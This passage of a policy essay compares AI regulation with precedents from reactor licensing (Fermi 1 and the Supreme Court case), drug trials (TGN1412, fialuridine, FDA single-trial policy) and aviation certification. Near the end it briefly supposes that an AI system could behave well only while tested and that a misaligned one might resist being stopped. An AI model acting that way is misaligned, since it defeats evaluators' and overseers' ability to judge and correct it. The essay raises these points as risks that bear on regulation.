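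In July the company amended its application and promised to do many of the experiments the committee had recommended. The AEC's staff agreed with the committee that nobody could yet vouch for the reactor's safety, but were more optimistic about the research and recommended a permit. The commissioners approved it on 1 August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily do this. He argued that waiting might delay a very important programme and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. Thomas Murray voted against after hearing that the committee's views had not changed.

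Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told Congress in June, before anyone had voted, that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the committee's report and asked Congress to keep it confidential, although an AEC staff member had already given the company a copy. The AEC released the report in October and admitted to Congress that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

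The regulation then in force was looser than today's. An applicant who lacked some information had to say what was missing, why, and roughly when it would arrive. The AEC then had to be satisfied that it knew enough to provide reasonable assurance about a reactor "of the general type proposed". The regulation did not require the company to run a research programme. The company offered one because the advisory committee had objected, so the modern clause requires something the AEC first obtained by bargaining.

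### The unions go to court

On 31 August 1956 three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a public hearing. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the unions had political motives as well as safety concerns. They wanted publicly owned power, and leading Democrats had encouraged them in an election year. The unions did not oppose nuclear energy. Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, said they would support the reactor if it turned out to be safe.

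The hearing ran from January to August 1957 and was the first time experts had to defend the safety of an American reactor in public. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist who advised the company, proposed a way to detect early the fault that had appeared in EBR-I. Engineers would make the reactor's power oscillate at a low level and measure how it responded. He thought tests at 50 to 100 megawatts of heat would reveal an instability that might otherwise first appear at 300. Manson Benedict, one of the more cautious members of the advisory committee, accepted the idea but wanted researchers to find the cause of the trouble in EBR-I before anyone relied on the method. Four other members testified that research had progressed and that they stood by the report of June 1956.

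The unions were at a disadvantage throughout the hearing. The AEC had warned its consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws, and no nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Construction continued during the hearing, and halfway through it the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million of research and other help.

The AEC confirmed the permit in December 1958 and again, after the unions objected, in May 1959. It acknowledged in its findings that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material, but it expected research to settle the matter before the reactor started up. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC by two to one, holding that the agency had to be as sure of safety when it allowed construction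 as when it allowed operation.

A year later, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the AEC could put off a definitive safety finding until it licensed operation. Congress had plainly intended a step-by-step procedure, he reasoned, and the AEC's regulation openly allowed a first finding based on incomplete information. Reactors were also changing so fast, he added, that problems that looked insuperable might be solved tomorrow, "perhaps in the very process of construction itself". Congress had known about the practice for years and had left it alone, and the AEC had handled all nine of its permits for developmental power reactors in the same way.

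The court did not rule on whether the reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, had written to a senator that because the law left safety to the AEC, the AEC could make mistakes that nobody else could correct, "and if the mistake is bad enough, tragedy may follow".

### Sunk investment

Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Hugo Black. He thought the law required a finding on safety before construction, and he called the AEC's approach "light-hearted" given how dangerous nuclear power was. Once a company has spent millions on a reactor, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", because the company wants to save its investment and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when Congress debated the law in 1954.

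The majority replied that the law absolutely barred the AEC from considering the investment. The company had known from the start that it might lose all its money, and had accepted the risk. Brennan wrote, "It may be that an operating license will never be issued". Before the reactor could operate, the company would have to file a full hazards report, the advisory committee would have to report publicly, and the unions could contest the licence at a hearing and then in court. The company could then raise the power only in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

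This answer is good on the law but weaker on how officials behave. Douglas was predicting what they would do with a finished reactor in front of them, and the majority replied that it could not assume they would exceed their powers. But the majority's own account of the 1954 debate gives its side some support. Industry witnesses complained to Congress that a company might build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it, which they said would scare off investors. Congress did not change the bill. The people with money at stake evidently did not think that a construction permit guaranteed a licence.

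Two later cases show that regulators can hold out against a very large investment, though neither ended with a final refusal to license a completed plant. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the quality of the work. After the owner appealed, the board held more hearings and approved the plant before the end of the year. At the Zimmer plant in Ohio, the NRC stopped safety-related construction in 1982 over poor quality control. The owners abandoned the nearly finished reactor and converted the site to burn coal.

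Douglas's argument applies to any system of staged permission, and it gets stronger as the first stage gets more expensive. One remedy is to demand more evidence before the spending starts, but much of the evidence about a new kind of reactor comes from building it. Another is to separate the regulator from the promoter, as Congress did when it abolished the AEC, which had to judge a reactor it was also subsidizing.

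### What happened to the reactor

The AEC granted the operating licence in 1963, at first for very low power, and the reactor sustained its first chain reaction that August. By then, experiments with a new core at EBR-I had confirmed that the instability came from fuel rods bending, and that a core with firmly braced rods was stable. EBR-II started producing electricity in 1964, so engineers had some experience with a reactor more like the Detroit one before the AEC allowed the Detroit reactor to run at high power at the end of 1965.

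On 5 October 1966 the operators were slowly raising the reactor's power when they noticed odd readings, and then radiation alarms went off in the containment building. They shut the reactor down. Fuel had melted in two assemblies. Nobody was hurt, and no abnormal amount of radiation escaped the plant.

Investigators took more than a year to find the cause. A piece of zirconium sheet had come loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel, and the flowing sodium coolant had pushed it against the inlets of the fuel assemblies, blocking the flow. The sheet was part of a lining that the designers had added late in the project to protect the bottom of the vessel if fuel ever melted.

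The company repaired the reactor and restarted it in 1970, but it never ran for long at full power. In 1972 the AEC declined to extend the licence, and that November the company, which was short of money, decided to close the plant permanently.

Brooks's 1956 description fits the accident very well. The research programme dealt with the questions people had listed, above all how the core behaved as it heated up, but the fuel melted because of a loose piece of metal that nobody had anticipated. A rule that requires applicants to name their unsolved problems therefore covers only the problems they think of, and Fermi 1's team missed this one even though it included some of the best nuclear physicists in the world.

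The other precautions mattered more that day. The reactor was running far below full power because the operators were raising the power in stages. It also had alarms, a way to shut down quickly and a containment building, none of which depended on anyone having predicted the loose sheet. The operators had time to notice that something was wrong, and investigators could later take the reactor apart to find the cause.

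### How far the precedent goes

The case shows that a developer can submit a safety document while the central problems are unsolved, which answers a common objection to asking for an alignment plan. In 1956 the only American fast breeder had just partly melted for reasons nobody fully understood. The AEC still required a written account of the hazards, and the company wrote one. The lack of answers affected what the company had to promise and when it had to deliver.

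The Lagoona Beach case is a poor precedent for letting a developer go ahead based on a plan, though. The commissioners had to find reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run there without undue risk, and their own expert committee had said it lacked the information to give that assurance. They made the finding anyway, largely because they were more optimistic and wanted the programme to progress. A regulator can therefore meet the wording of the rule by treating hope as assurance. The finding is meaningful only if officials sometimes refuse to make it, and the NRC does sometimes reject an application at the first stage, as it did with the start-up Oklo in 2022.

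The physicists in 1956 disagreed about how the reactor would behave, but they broadly agreed on which experiments would settle the question. They could build a new core for EBR-I, brace the rods and see whether it was stable. A research programme can be "reasonably designed to resolve" a question only if someone knows what an answer would look like. Alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as an answer, and Christiano and Yudkowsky's dispute over experiments on weaker systems is a major example. This disagreement is a better argument for the maturity reading than the general complaint that the technology is new.

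The AEC could safely let the company build first because a reactor without fuel poses no radiation hazard. When the unions lost their case in 1961, after almost five years of construction, the plant had not exposed anyone to radiation. If the AEC had then refused the operating licence, the company would have lost its money without any loss to the public. Staged permission works only if the final approval is required before the danger begins.

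## Drug approval: evidence from trials without a full theory of the drug

Unlike a reactor, which endangers nobody until it is fuelled, a new drug can injure the first person who takes it, years before a regulator decides whether a company may sell it. Researchers can't find out what a drug does to people without giving it to some of them, so American law requires a regulatory review before the first human trial as well as before sale. Companies often pass both reviews without knowing how their drug works, which makes medicine a natural precedent for AI systems whose behaviour developers can measure but not fully explain.

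### From animals to the pharmacy

A company first tests a drug in cell cultures and animals, mainly to learn which organs it damages and at what dose. The company then submits an investigational new drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application includes the animal results, manufacturing details, a protocol for the proposed trial, data from any earlier human research, and information about the investigators.

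The FDA has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the trial may begin, as long as an independent ethics committee has also agreed. The FDA can block the trial with a clinical hold if the volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The company therefore carries the burden of proof, even though the FDA's silence counts as permission.

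| Stage | People who take the drug | Typical length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | None | 2 to 6.5 years | Find out how the drug affects living organisms |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80, usually healthy volunteers | 1.5 years | Check basic safety and blood levels at different doses |
| Phase 2 | Up to 100, or a few hundred, with the disorder | 2 years | See whether the drug works, and at what dose |
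| Phase 3 | 300 to 30,000 with the disorder | 3.5 years | Compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment |

These figures come from Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*, except that Hope Clinic's *About Clinical Trials* puts phase 2 in the hundreds.

After phase 3 the company submits a new drug application, or a biologics licence application for products such as antibodies and gene therapies. The application includes all the trial results, the manufacturing controls and the proposed label. If the FDA approves the drug, the company must keep reporting side effects, since even a large trial can miss rare ones. The agency can require further studies, order a new warning or withdraw the approval.

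### The plan and the evidence

The application to start human trials includes a general plan for the coming year. Federal regulations require the company to give its reasons for studying the drug, the diseases it will study, the kinds of trials it intends to run and roughly how many patients will take part. It must also name any especially serious risks that earlier results suggest. If it hasn't planned the whole year, it must say so. This plan is close to the document Bensinger asked AI companies for.

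The protocol for each trial is more specific. It sets out who may join, what doses they get, what the researchers will measure and when they will stop. Phase 1 protocols can be fairly loose, but a phase 3 protocol normally fixes the main outcome and the statistical analysis before anyone sees the results. This stops a company from measuring many outcomes and reporting the best one. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking good on any one measure, its chance of looking good on at least one of 20 independent measures is about 40%.

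A trial protocol therefore specifies in advance what would count as failure. The reader who wanted OpenAI to publish predictions that could prove its assumptions false was asking it to do the same.

To get approval, a company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Congress added this requirement in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the statutory definition. The evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, including clinical investigations, and must be enough to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. In a well-controlled investigation, researchers compare treated patients with a suitable group who did not get the drug, usually by assigning people at random.

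FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) recounts that people generally took the standard to require two such trials until 1997, when Congress explicitly allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

The company must separately test whether the drug is safe. The FDA weighs the harms against the benefits, so the acceptable level of harm varies between drugs. Regulators will accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a headache pill.

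### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The standard doesn't require anyone to know why a drug works. Under American labelling rules, a manufacturer that doesn't know the mechanism has to say so on the label. The label for lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, states that the drug's mechanism as a mood stabilizer is unknown. The labels for modafinil, which keeps people with narcolepsy awake, and levetiracetam, a common epilepsy drug, also describe the mechanism as unknown. Researchers know which protein levetiracetam binds to in the brain, but the label presents this only as a possible part of the explanation.

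Lithium is also poisonous at doses not far above the effective ones. Doctors manage this risk by measuring the lithium level in the patient's blood, which they can do without a theory of how mood works.

Random assignment makes it possible to test whether a drug works without knowing how it works. If chance alone decides who gets the drug, and many more people recover in the treated group, then the drug very probably caused the difference. But the trial establishes this only for the product, dose, patients and period studied. To rely on the result afterwards, a regulator needs four other things to be true.

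1. The product is stable. The tablets in the pharmacy contain the same substance as the tablets in the trial.
2. The people in the trial resemble the future users in the ways that affect the result.
3. If the drug turns out to be dangerous, the harm stays with the people who took it.
4. Somebody can stop the trial or the sales, and stopping prevents most of the harm.

These conditions provide much of the safety assurance that an explanation of the drug would otherwise provide. A 2006 trial in London met only some of them.

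### Six volunteers in London

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped to use against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It attached to CD28, a receptor on white blood cells called T cells. T cells normally need two signals before they multiply, but TGN1412 could activate them with only one. TeGenero hoped the antibody would mainly increase the number of T cells that restrain the immune system.

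On 13 March 2006 six healthy young men received TGN1412 in a private trial unit at Northwick Park Hospital. All six soon developed a cytokine storm, a massive release of the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. Their organs began to fail and they went into intensive care. All survived, but *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody engineering, notes that some suffered permanent injuries.

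The starting dose looked very cautious. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that macaque monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The FDA's method at the time was to divide this figure by about 3 to adjust for body size, which gave 16, and then by 10 for safety, which gave 1.6. TeGenero chose an even lower dose of 0.1, one five-hundredth of what the monkeys had tolerated.

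This reasoning starts from the highest dose that does no harm in animals. The alternative is to start from the lowest dose that should have any effect in humans, known as the minimal anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL. For an antibody, one can estimate how many of its target receptors a dose will cover:

fraction covered = *C* / (*C* + *K*)

Here *C* is the concentration of the antibody in the blood and *K* is the concentration at which it covers half of the receptors. For TGN1412, *K* was about 1.9 nanomolar (a unit of concentration). A dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram puts about 7 milligrams into a man of average weight, and in 2.5 litres of blood plasma that makes *C* about 19 nanomolar. The fraction covered is then 19 / (19 + 1.9), or 91%. The volunteers' first dose was therefore close to the largest that could make any difference. To cover only 10% of the receptors, TeGenero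 would have had to give roughly a ninetieth as much. (Attarwala lists MABEL among the methods behind the starting dose, which is hard to square with this figure.)

The monkey tests were misleading because macaques differed from humans in a way nobody had checked. TeGenero chose macaques because TGN1412 bound to their CD28 receptor about as strongly as to the human one, and the company believed that the outer part of the receptor was identical in both species. Its brochure for investigators cited no source for this, and a later review found differences of up to 4% in the part where TGN1412 attaches.

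Which cells carry the receptor seems to have mattered more. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting human doses, traces the failure to effector memory T cells, which react quickly to infections the body has had before. In humans these cells carry CD28 and can release large amounts of cytokines, but in the macaques they mostly lack CD28. *Living in LALA land?* adds that the T cells activated only if the other end of the antibody attached to receptors too, which researchers seem to have underestimated.

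There had been some warning signs. Cytokine levels rose moderately in the monkeys, other antibodies had caused similar reactions in a few patients, and TeGenero's own brochure mentioned the possibility of a cytokine storm. The company had also run too few tests on human cells.

### Which conditions failed

The product was stable, British inspectors found nothing wrong with how it had been made, and the harm was confined to the volunteers. But the evidence came from a sample that did not resemble the next group of users. Before a first human trial, the sample consists of animals, and judging whether macaques are similar enough to people requires some knowledge of how the drug acts. Manufacturers can admit on the labels for lithium and modafinil that they do not know how the drugs work, because those drugs have already been through trials in thousands of people, but no such evidence exists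 at the start of phase 1.

The trial could be stopped, but stopping it was useless because the staff gave the men their infusions within a short time of each other and nobody could remove the antibody afterward. According to Attarwala, the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when the sixth received the antibody. If the staff had treated one man and waited until the next day, the trial would very probably have injured one person instead of six.

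Stopping a trial can also come too late when the harm is slow. In 1993 American researchers were testing fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the patients received, and researchers had at first found no liver damage in an earlier study, in which 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks. In the 13th week of the next trial a patient's liver suddenly failed. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but the damage continued to develop in other patients. Five people died and two survived only with liver transplants. When researchers later gave fialuridine to infected woodchucks, the animals did well for eight weeks and began to sicken in the 12th. The original animal tests might have revealed the danger if they had lasted longer.

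The European Medicines Agency (EMA) responded to the London trial with a guideline in 2007. For high-risk products, companies had to estimate the MABEL, using human cells as well as animals. If this gave a different starting dose from the older method, they had to use the lower one unless they could justify the higher. They also had to dose a single volunteer first and wait long enough to see any reaction before dosing the next.

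*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* explains that the EMA revised the guideline after another trial, in Rennes, France, where a volunteer died in 2016 after repeated doses of an experimental drug that acted on the nervous system. The other members of the volunteer's group received their next dose the morning after the volunteer went into hospital. In the revision, the EMA therefore paid more attention to how researchers increase and repeat doses after the first dose.

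After the London disaster, European regulators asked companies to find out more about how their drugs act in human tissue, rather than to run more tests on monkeys. They did so because, before a drug is first tested in people, only knowledge of its mechanism can show whether the animal results apply to humans.

### One trial instead of two

The FDA has recently been moving towards greater reliance on mechanism in its approval decisions. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's centre for biological products, and Marty Makary, then its commissioner, announced that a single well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for approval. Confirmatory evidence can include laboratory work on the mechanism, animal studies, data on similar drugs or records from ordinary medical care.

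They began with the case for the old practice of requiring two trials. By the usual statistical test, an inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in both of two trials. They argued that this difference matters less now because companies no longer test substances they know almost nothing about.

As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 drugs enter their main trials, only 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones would pass, so a fifth of the successes would be false. With two trials each, 81 working drugs and probably no more than one useless drug would pass. Now suppose researchers understand the disease so well that 500 of the 1,000 drugs work. With one trial each, 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones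 would pass, so fewer than 3% of the successes would be false. Good biology can therefore prevent many of the false successes that a second trial would, but only if it improves the choice of drugs. Prasad and Makary did not estimate how often it does.

They kept the right to ask for more trials, for instance if a drug's mechanism is "nebulous". They also pointed out that more trials don't help when each has the same flaw, such as comparing the new drug with an outdated treatment. But a second trial can save a drug programme when something goes wrong in the first. In Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, two industry advisers assume a 4% chance that a supply failure spoils any given trial. The chance of having no sound trial is then 4% with one trial and 0.16% with two independent trials.

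In practice the FDA had been accepting single trials for years. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the American market in 2020 had only one main trial behind them. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study, and thought this raised concerns about the strength of the evidence. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. In September 2026 the EMA's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

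The law itself has not changed since 1997. In June 2026 the FDA published draft guidance that offers companies two main routes to approval on one trial. They can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from trials of related drugs or diseases, or run one "highly persuasive" trial and support it with early-phase results. King & Spalding warns that a company may still need a larger or longer trial to answer questions about safety. The comment period ended on 22 September, and the guidance was still a draft in early December. Makary and Prasad have left the agency.

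### Treatments for a handful of patients

Some diseases are too rare for a conventional trial. In 2025 doctors treated a severe inherited liver disorder in a newborn, known as Baby K.J., with a gene-editing therapy designed for the baby's mutation. The FDA cleared the treatment in about a week, according to AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025). That November, FDA leaders Prasad and Makary used the case to propose a "plausible mechanism" pathway.

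The FDA published draft guidance on the idea in February 2026. A company has to identify the abnormality that causes the disease and show that its therapy acts on that cause or close to it. It also needs good records of how the disease develops without treatment and confirmation that the therapy reached its target. Full approval also requires an improvement in patients' health or in a biological measure that reliably predicts one. If the mechanism is well supported, the company may then be able to add versions for other mutations without testing those versions in a trial. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*, another law firm's summary, stresses that the draft keeps the existing legal standard and does not create a new kind of approval, even though the original proposal used the word "pathway".

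In October the FDA added a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on how this would work for gene editing. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* explains that a company would set limits in advance on which parts of the treatment may vary. A new version within those limits might need only laboratory tests, including its own test for unintended edits, while a change that added significant new risks could require a new application. Comments closed on 27 November, and neither draft is binding.

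Companies that can use this approach know which mutation causes the disease and can check that they have corrected it. With lithium, nobody knows the mechanism, but the trials are good. Drug regulators will accept less evidence about mechanism when they have more evidence from trials, and vice versa.

### The same conditions for AI

The FDA's practice shows that regulators can demand evidence about a product nobody understands, and can approve the product if the evidence is good. This supports part of the argument someone could make that AI developers need not explain their models because psychiatrists can't explain lithium. It also counts against the maturity reading, because the FDA applies its rules to molecules that no human has ever taken. The mature element is the controlled trial. But a trial can stand in for an explanation only under the four conditions, and an advanced AI system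 meets them much less well than a drug does.

A model is in one way more stable than a pill, since a company can freeze its weights and make perfect copies. But its behaviour depends on the instructions, tools and memory that people give it, and companies replace their models often. The October draft on gene editing suggests a way to handle updates, which is to set limits in advance on what a company may change without new trials. A harder problem is that a model, unlike a drug, could behave well only while it is being tested, so even accurate trial results might not predict what it does after release.

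A test sample that resembles later use is also hard to find. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition and a stated group of patients. A company could specify the use of a system that reads chest X-rays in much the same way, but not every use of a general-purpose model, since some become possible only once the model exists. Testing a weaker model first has the same problem as TeGenero's tests on macaques. The weaker model may match the stronger one in every respect that researchers thought to compare but differ in the one that matters.

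An AI model can also harm people who don't use it. Patients in a trial have agreed to take a risk, and a bad drug rarely hurts anyone who doesn't take it. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used the model. Yudkowsky fears a case in which everyone is exposed to the harm.

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published, and a badly misaligned system might try to prevent people from stopping it. For systems that people can still control, the practice of treating one volunteer first works fairly well. A developer can release a model to a small group and watch. It then has to decide how long to wait before releasing the model more widely, and harm can appear late. The fialuridine researchers saw no sign of danger for 12 weeks.

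## Whether the rules waited until the technology was understood

According to the maturity reading, regulators demanded safety evidence only once a technology had operating experience, tested models of failure, accepted methods and survivable failures. The dates are easy to check in the American record.

| Technology | First use | First mandatory review | First detailed standard | What prompted the rules |
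|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1903 | 1926, under the Air Commerce Act | Late 1920s, airworthiness requirements | Crashes, and an industry that wanted public confidence |
| Aircraft software | 1970s | None of its own; regulators reviewed it with the rest of the aircraft | 1982, the first version of DO-178C | Digital equipment that older methods did not fit |
| Reactors | 1942 | Committee reviews from 1947, compulsory hazard reports by 1951, licences under the 1954 Act | 1971, general design criteria | Fear of an accident that had not happened |
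| Drugs | Antiquity | 1938, under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 1970, rules defining a well-controlled trial | Sulfanilamide in 1937, then thalidomide |

In every row, the detailed standard came after the first review, soon after for aircraft and decades later for reactors and drugs. So accepted methods never came first, and they probably couldn't have, since nobody works out an official way to meet a requirement that doesn't exist yet. The other three parts of maturity need a closer look.

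### Aircraft before and after the jet

When Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, people had been flying for 23 years and thousands of pilots had flown in a world war. By then, engineers had plenty of operating experience and failures to study. Much of the industry wanted the law because crashes were scaring off passengers and investors.

Their models of failure were poor, though. In March 1931, when the government had been certifying aircraft for four years, a Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas. All eight people on board died, including the football coach Knute Rockne. Moisture had got into the wooden wing and weakened the glue, and inspectors could not see the damage without opening the wing.

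LeCun's comparison of AI safety with turbojet safety in 1920 is partly fair, because nobody could have written a useful standard for jets then. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939. But the version CoinGeek reported, about regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, is weaker, because Congress made aircraft certification compulsory at that time. The law applied to aircraft in general, so it covered jets without mentioning them.

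The first jet airliner, the Comet, was British, and Britain had required certificates of airworthiness since 1919. The manufacturer, de Havilland, obtained one, and the Comet began carrying passengers in 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized its cabin until it split from metal fatigue, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland's own test cabin had lasted more than 15,000 pressurizations, but the engineers had first loaded it to twice its working pressure, which happened to make the metal more resistant to fatigue.

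The Comet supports LeCun's account that aircraft became safe through mistakes that killed some people and from which engineers learned a great deal. But the British regulator also demanded evidence of safety before anyone properly understood metal fatigue, the failure that mattered most. When that evidence proved wrong, the British found out why and demanded better tests. Nobody proposed waiving certification until engineers understood fatigue.

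### A drug law older than the controlled trial

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet and poisonous solvent. The company checked the flavour but did not test whether the mixture was toxic, and no law required such a test. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

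The 1938 Act made companies submit safety evidence before selling a new drug. It allowed the government to refuse an application that lacked "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". Congress did not specify those methods, and the best one, the randomized controlled trial, hardly existed. Historians usually date the modern randomized trial to a British test of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, published in 1948, ten years after the Act. Controlled trials are now the most mature part of drug regulation. Because the Act left the methods open, regulators could demand stricter tests as science improved, without a new law each time.

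Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had only this law to work with when an application for thalidomide arrived in 1960. She kept sending it back because the evidence was thin, and later asked about reports of nerve damage. Meanwhile, thalidomide was causing severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Kelsey had not predicted this, but the application left ordinary safety questions unanswered, and that was enough to keep the drug off the American market, apart from samples the company had given doctors in supposed trials. Those samples are one reason the government began reviewing human trials in advance after 1962.

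The second premise of the maturity reading is therefore false for drugs and at best half true for aircraft. Its supporters could make the weaker claim that rules follow disasters, which is accurate for drugs. But this does little to justify waiting with AI. A legislature can learn from 100 deaths, but if Yudkowsky is right about the first serious failure of a superhuman AI, no legislature would be left to learn from it.

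### Reactors and trials on paper

Reactors are the exception to the pattern, because the reviews came before the first disaster. In June 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. As Mazuzan and Walker recount, Teller reasoned that a mistake in designing a car might kill up to ten people and a mistake in an aircraft 150, while a reactor accident could endanger a whole city. He concluded that ordinary trial and error was too dangerous and that the trials "had to be on paper".

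The committee required a designer to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment that would prevent it. It then tried to think of something worse. If it found a plausible accident that the designer had missed, it judged the analysis inadequate.

In 1947, the first engineer on the committee told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience, not theory, and he thought nobody could establish them for machines so new. He resigned after the first meeting, officially because he was busy. He had argued, in effect, that the rules should wait until the technology was understood, but the AEC went ahead without him. Mazuzan and Walker believe the AEC's effort was the first attempt to foresee a major industry's possible accidents and prevent them in advance.

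By 1951 the AEC required a written hazards summary for each planned reactor. One that survives is Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Aircraft Reactor Experiment Hazards Summary Report*, from about 1952. The experiment, in Tennessee, was meant to show whether a reactor could power an aircraft. Its fuel was uranium in a molten salt, which flowed through the reactor and carried the heat away. Engineers had tested the pumps, seals and valves separately with the salt, but never together in a working reactor. Even so, the report runs to 116 pages. It covers leaks, frozen fuel, sabotage, bombing, the local winds and groundwater, and the number of people living nearby, and has a section headed "The Ultimate Catastrophe". The engineers also worked out what would happen if one fuel tube suddenly became blocked, and a blockage did melt fuel in the Detroit reactor some 14 years later.

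Reactors therefore look like a clear counterexample to the maturity reading, but there are two reasons to hesitate. The physics was unusually well known. By 1947 the government had run large plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, Washington, for almost three years. Engineers could also calculate roughly how much radioactive material a reactor contained, which set a limit on the worst accident. In 1950 the committee used this to propose a rule of thumb for how far the public should live from a reactor:

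distance in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

The Oak Ridge experiment had an output of 3,000 kilowatts, so it needed an exclusion radius of about 0.55 miles. The AEC owned all the land within 1.9 miles. The formula doesn't depend on how an accident starts, so people could use it without being able to predict accidents. It became impractical as reactors grew, and the AEC came to rely on containment buildings instead. A modern plant producing three million kilowatts of heat would need a radius of more than 17 miles. Nobody has a comparable limit on the harm that a misaligned AI could do.

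The other reason is that the government was reviewing itself. Until 1954 the AEC owned nearly every reactor in the country. Its contractors had no investors to disappoint, the committee could only advise, and the commissioners kept the decision about how much safety to trade for progress. Such a review is weak precedent for imposing the same demand on an unwilling company. The AEC did send the same committee an early outside proposal, for a reactor on a busy college campus, according to NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, but a university was unlikely to resist review.

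This objection is much weaker after 1954. That year Congress opened the industry to private companies and required them to apply for licences, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant started up. Lawmakers knew the technology was immature, so the Act created two classes of licence. Companies could get commercial licences only once reactors had shown practical value. Until then they still needed a developmental licence, for which the AEC was to impose the minimum regulation consistent with public health and safety.

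The regulators were hardly ready either. When the AEC's new licensing division took over the hazard review staff, it consisted of a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within a year the staff included 14 professionals. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that unnecessary regulation would end the technology before it could develop. The AEC had to write most of its rules while the first applications were already pending.

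### Machine learning in aircraft

Regulators still encounter technologies that their methods do not suit. Neural networks in aircraft are the closest case to AI alignment, because engineers train them instead of designing them.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation, but acknowledges that the industry has no method for showing this. The FAA concludes that its existing software guidance is inadequate for neural networks because nobody can trace their trained weights back to written requirements. It still expects its basic regulations to be adequate for networks that don't change after training. Those regulations require a manufacturer to show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures do acceptably little harm, but don't specify how.

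The demand for assurance has therefore stayed in place without an accepted method for meeting it, much as in 1938. The FAA is starting where mistakes would do less harm. Companies can gain experience with small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would be minor, and FAA engineers agree with each company on the evidence needed for each project. The agency is much more cautious about systems that keep learning in flight, because nobody can check each version in advance. It regards the assurance of these systems as a research topic that may need new regulations.

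The European regulator has moved further towards written rules. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people, from those that only process information to advanced automation with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications, for systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March, and by September EASA had not yet responded to the comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. In June EASA extended its draft guidance to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding good results.

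EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant some basic questions before discussing how to approve a system: what it is for, what its limits are, what part people will play, where the data come from, what evidence supports it, and how the company will monitor it in service. An applicant could answer most of these early in a project, and the answers would amount to a short plan.

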